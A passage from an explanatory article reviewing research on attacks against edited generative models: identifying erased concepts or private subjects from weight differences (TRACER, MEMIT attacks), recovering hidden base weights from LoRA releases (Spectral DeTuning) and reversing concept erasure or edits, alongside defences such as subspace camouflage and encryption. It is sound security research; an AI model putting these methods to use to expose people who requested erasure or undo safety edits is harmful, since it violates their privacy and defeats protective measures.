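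In the main test, Deng and colleagues erased sets of objects and counted a success only if TRACER named every erased object and no others. The table shows how often TRACER succeeded. EraseAnything is a fine-tuning method that EraseAnything++ builds on. A dash means there was no test, usually because the erasure method couldn't erase that many concepts without failing or damaging the model.

| Editing method and model | 1 erased | 3 erased | 5 erased | 10 erased | 20 erased |
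|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MACE, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| ConceptPrune, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | – |
| ESD, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | – | – |
| SPEED, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% | 100% | – | – | – |
| UCE, Stable Diffusion 3 | 100% | 100% | 94% | – | – |
| EraseAnything, FLUX.1 | 100% | 100% | – | – | – |

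Results for painting styles were similar. TRACER again identified every set erased with UCE, with up to 20 styles per set, and 92% of the ten-style sets erased with ESD.

Deng and colleagues compared TRACER with two other ways to find the erased concepts. One generates pictures of every candidate with both models and picks the concepts that have faded most. The other adapts membership inference, which normally tests whether a particular image was in the training data, and picks the concepts whose denoising errors have grown most. All three methods searched the same 1,000 names and were given the number of erased concepts. The table shows the share of erased concepts each method found, so finding only some of them still counts.

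| Method | UCE: 1 erased | UCE: 3 erased | UCE: 5 erased | ESD: 1 erased | ESD: 3 erased | ESD: 5 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 60.0% | 24.0% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Comparing pictures | 92.0% | 68.7% | 36.6% | 82.0% | 33.3% | 16.2% |
| TRACER | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Collateral damage probably explains much of the gap. If erasing one dog breed also spoils pictures of another, the pictures alone don't show which breed the developer meant to erase. The footprint in the weights is more specific because the developer calculated the edit for particular embeddings. TRACER was also at least 150 times as fast as the alternatives on image models.

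Deng and colleagues also tested TRACER using only one changed matrix from each group that receives the same kind of input. When five concepts had been erased, it still found 94.8% of them after UCE and 84.0% after ESD. This fits the algebra, since UCE leaves the same directions in every matrix it edits.

The perfect scores need some qualification. The comparison used 50 edited models per setting, and if the main test did too, a true failure rate of up to about 6% could still produce a perfect score. According to the paper's appendix, the erased objects came from a pool of 20, which would leave only one possible set to identify when 20 objects were erased, but another passage refers to a pool of 50. The paper also reports the rate of exact identification after ESD erased five objects as 94% in one place and 100% in another. These problems don't cast much doubt on the main finding for UCE,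 which the algebra independently supports.

A more important condition is that the vocabulary contain the erased concept. In the object tests, every target was among the 1,000 candidate names. Deng and colleagues also describe a search that builds phrases of up to three words, but report no accuracy figures for it.

### When the list is private

A painter who has complained publicly about imitations loses little if people learn that a developer has erased her style. The risk is greater for a small group of people who have asked in confidence to be erased. The base model may be able to draw thousands of people, so an attacker can't tell from a copy of it who made the request. With the footprint as well, the attacker could identify those people and target them.

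Deng and colleagues motivated their work with this scenario but didn't test it. In preliminary checks, the methods they tried on faces also damaged unrelated content, so they left faces out. The result for UCE will probably carry over to people's names, because a name enters the formula as an embedding, like any other concept. An attacker would still need a list of candidate names, which is easier to compile for actors than for private individuals.

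Unnecessary edits could make the leak worse. A cautious developer might erase every submitted name without checking whether the model can draw that person. The footprint would then contain traces of people the base model could not draw.

### The same leak in language models

Developers also edit language models to remove private facts, such as someone's phone number. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, by Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), shows that these edits can expose the people they are meant to protect. The editing methods they attack include MEMIT, which changes many facts at once. Its formula is closely related to UCE's, and Gandikota and colleagues derive it from their own objective in an appendix.

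As with UCE, the rank of the weight change gives the number of edits, and its rows contain distorted versions of the subjects' internal vectors. An attacker can use general text to estimate and correct the distortion, and for MEMIT about 100 samples worked nearly as well as 100,000. The attacker also needs the weights before and after the edit, knowledge of the editing method, and a list of candidates that includes the true subjects.

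The attack found 93 to 100% of the subjects on average in batches of 10 to 100 edits, across three language models and two editing methods. A simpler attack that compared only the models' outputs did worse on large batches. For 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact, a standard set of facts for editing experiments, the simpler attack found 68% of the subjects, while the attack on the weights found 99%.

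The attacker can then look for the edited fact. An edit makes the model unusually confident about the edited statement, so the attacker finds the sentence about the subject with the largest gain in confidence and gives that sentence to the base model to recover the original answer. The original answer was among the attack's top 20 results for 74 to 81% of edits on CounterFact and 42 to 65% on a second dataset of questions.

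### Camouflaging the edit

Sun, Luo and colleagues propose a defence called subspace camouflage. It mixes the vectors of real but unrelated subjects, called decoys, into the rows of the change, while keeping the effect on the true subjects the same. For a single target $c$, a decoy $d$ of the same length, and no correction for other concepts, the disguised change would be

$$\Delta W_{\text{disguised}}=(v^*-W_{\text{old}}c)\,\frac{\tilde c^{\,\top}}{\tilde c^{\,\top}c},\qquad \tilde c=c+\alpha d$$

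where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the camouflage. Multiplying by $c$ still gives the full intended shift. With $\alpha=1$, the row is equally similar to the target and the decoy, so an observer who looks only at the rows can't tell which is which.

The formula also shows that if the decoy is at right angles to the target, the decoy's value moves $\alpha$ times as far as the target's. To hide the erasure of one painter by using another as the decoy, the developer would have to disturb the second painter's style about as much as the first's.

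In experiments on Llama 3 with 100 MEMIT edits, the attack originally gave the true subjects an average rank of 51 among the candidates, close to the 50.5 that a perfect attack would achieve. At $\alpha=5$, the average rank was 394, and the edits still worked 96% of the time. At $\alpha=7$, the edits' success rate fell to 91% for MEMIT and 46% for AlphaEdit, a method that confines its changes to directions unused by preserved knowledge. The model also made more errors about the decoys once $\alpha$ reached 3.

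Sun, Luo and colleagues prove that an observer can't recover the true subjects from the structure of the disguised change alone if the observer knows nothing else about its columns. With UCE, an observer who has the base weights does know more, because each column is $W_{\text{old}}(a-c)$, which depends on both the target and the anchor. The observer can therefore compare the columns with candidate words. Camouflage for UCE would have to disguise the columns too, which would change what the edit does to the target.

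### Several models from one hidden base

The leaks described so far depend on access to the base weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows that withholding those weights may not be enough to prevent leaks. The paper assumes that a developer uses LoRA to make several models from one hidden base and merges each LoRA into the weights before release. An outsider sees only the merged matrices, $W_i'=W_{\text{old}}+M_i$, where each $M_i$ has low rank.

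A single release isn't enough to recover the original weights, because $W_1'$ can be split into a base matrix and a low-rank change in infinitely many ways. Subtracting one release from another removes the base and leaves the difference between their changes, $M_1-M_2$, which can also be split in many ways. With three releases, the base is in principle unique, provided the changes have low rank and share no directions. Spectral DeTuning recovers the base by searching for one shared matrix and a low-rank remainder for each release that together fit all the released weights. It needs no training data and doesn't run the model.

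Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on models whose base weights they already had, so they could check the recovered weights. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, they used five LoRAs that people had shared on Civitai. The table compares the recovered weights with those of one fine-tuned model and with the average of all five. Weight error is the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, averaged over layers. LPIPS here measures how different each estimate's pictures look from those of the true base model.

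| Estimate of the base model | Weight error (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | −6.9 | 0.514 |
| Average of five | −7.5 | 0.482 |
| Spectral DeTuning | −17.8 | 0.009 |

An LPIPS of 0.009 means the recovered model's pictures were almost identical to the base model's. For the language model Mistral 7B, which required more releases, the researchers used 12 models fine-tuned to follow instructions and 8 fine-tuned on human preferences. Recovering its weights took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

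Nobody seems to have tested Spectral DeTuning on closed-form edits. UCE appears to meet its main assumption, since the rank of each change is at most the number of edited embeddings. Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on six LoRAs with ranks from 8 to 100 and got an LPIPS of 0.073, so it might recover the original weights even after an edit with a hundred targets. Only the key and value matrices would need recovering, because UCE changes nothing else.

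The method recovers the weights that the releases have in common, which aren't necessarily those of the base model. If a developer erases Van Gogh's style and then makes five LoRA versions of the edited model, the shared matrix already includes the edit, so the method would return the edited weights. The base weights are at risk when each release is made directly from the base model, for example if one version suppresses painters, another celebrities and a third cartoon characters.

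Updates to an edited model can also leak information, even if nobody recovers the original weights. If a developer adds one painter to an existing edit and releases the new version, the difference between the two versions' weights has rank one and identifies that painter. Anyone who kept the old version can compute this difference.

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes a form of encryption for models and LoRAs and tests it against Spectral DeTuning. The recovery error stayed high even when the attacker had many LoRAs, and the scheme increased the parameter count of Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising network by only 0.19%. Encryption suits developers who can control who receives a key, but it is less useful for weights that anyone can download and run.

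### A single edited model

Someone who has only one edited model cannot isolate the edit by subtracting another set of weights, but the edit may still stand out from the rest of the matrix. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, using language models edited with ROME, whose formula has the same form as ReFACT's. They split the edited matrix into rank-one components and removed the strongest few, assuming that these contained the edit.

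An edit counted as reversed if the model's next token matched that of the original model. Removing the best number of components reversed 94% of edits to GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. For batches of 1,000 MEMIT edits, the best results were 47% to 67%. These figures measure how often the original behaviour returned, which can happen without recovering the original weights.

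This would probably not work as well on UCE. ROME makes the new fact unusually prominent in the matrix, whereas UCE gives the target a value that the base matrix already produced for the anchor. AlphaEdit's edits are also less prominent, so its results are a closer guide. Youssef and colleagues' best results on AlphaEdit were 81% for GPT2-XL, which required removing 475 components, and 64% for Llama 3, which required removing 2,162.

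For diffusion models, there is some evidence about recovering weights edited by ConceptPrune, which sets selected weights to zero. The zeros show where the edit took place. *Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment that assumed knowledge of either the signs or the sizes of the missing weights. Correct signs mattered much more than correct sizes. With the correct signs, filling in sizes taken from the remaining weights in the same neurons partly restored erased concepts in some cases. Because the experiment assumed perfect knowledge of the signs, it doesn't by itself show that an outsider could do the same.

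UCE has a different weakness, because it multiplies every key and value matrix by the same matrix $A$. Someone who knew the exact lists and settings could calculate $A$ and, if it is invertible, could in principle recover the base weights from the edited model alone. There seems to be no published test of this. Rounding would limit the accuracy, especially if $A$ is nearly non-invertible. In the earlier example with the preserved concept as the anchor and a small penalty, errors could grow by a factor of about 37.

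An edit that removes a direction completely, like the plain projection $W_{\text{old}}(I-cc^\top)$, can't be inverted. Many different base matrices give the same edited matrix, so even someone who knew the target and the formula couldn't tell from the edited matrix alone which one the developer started with.
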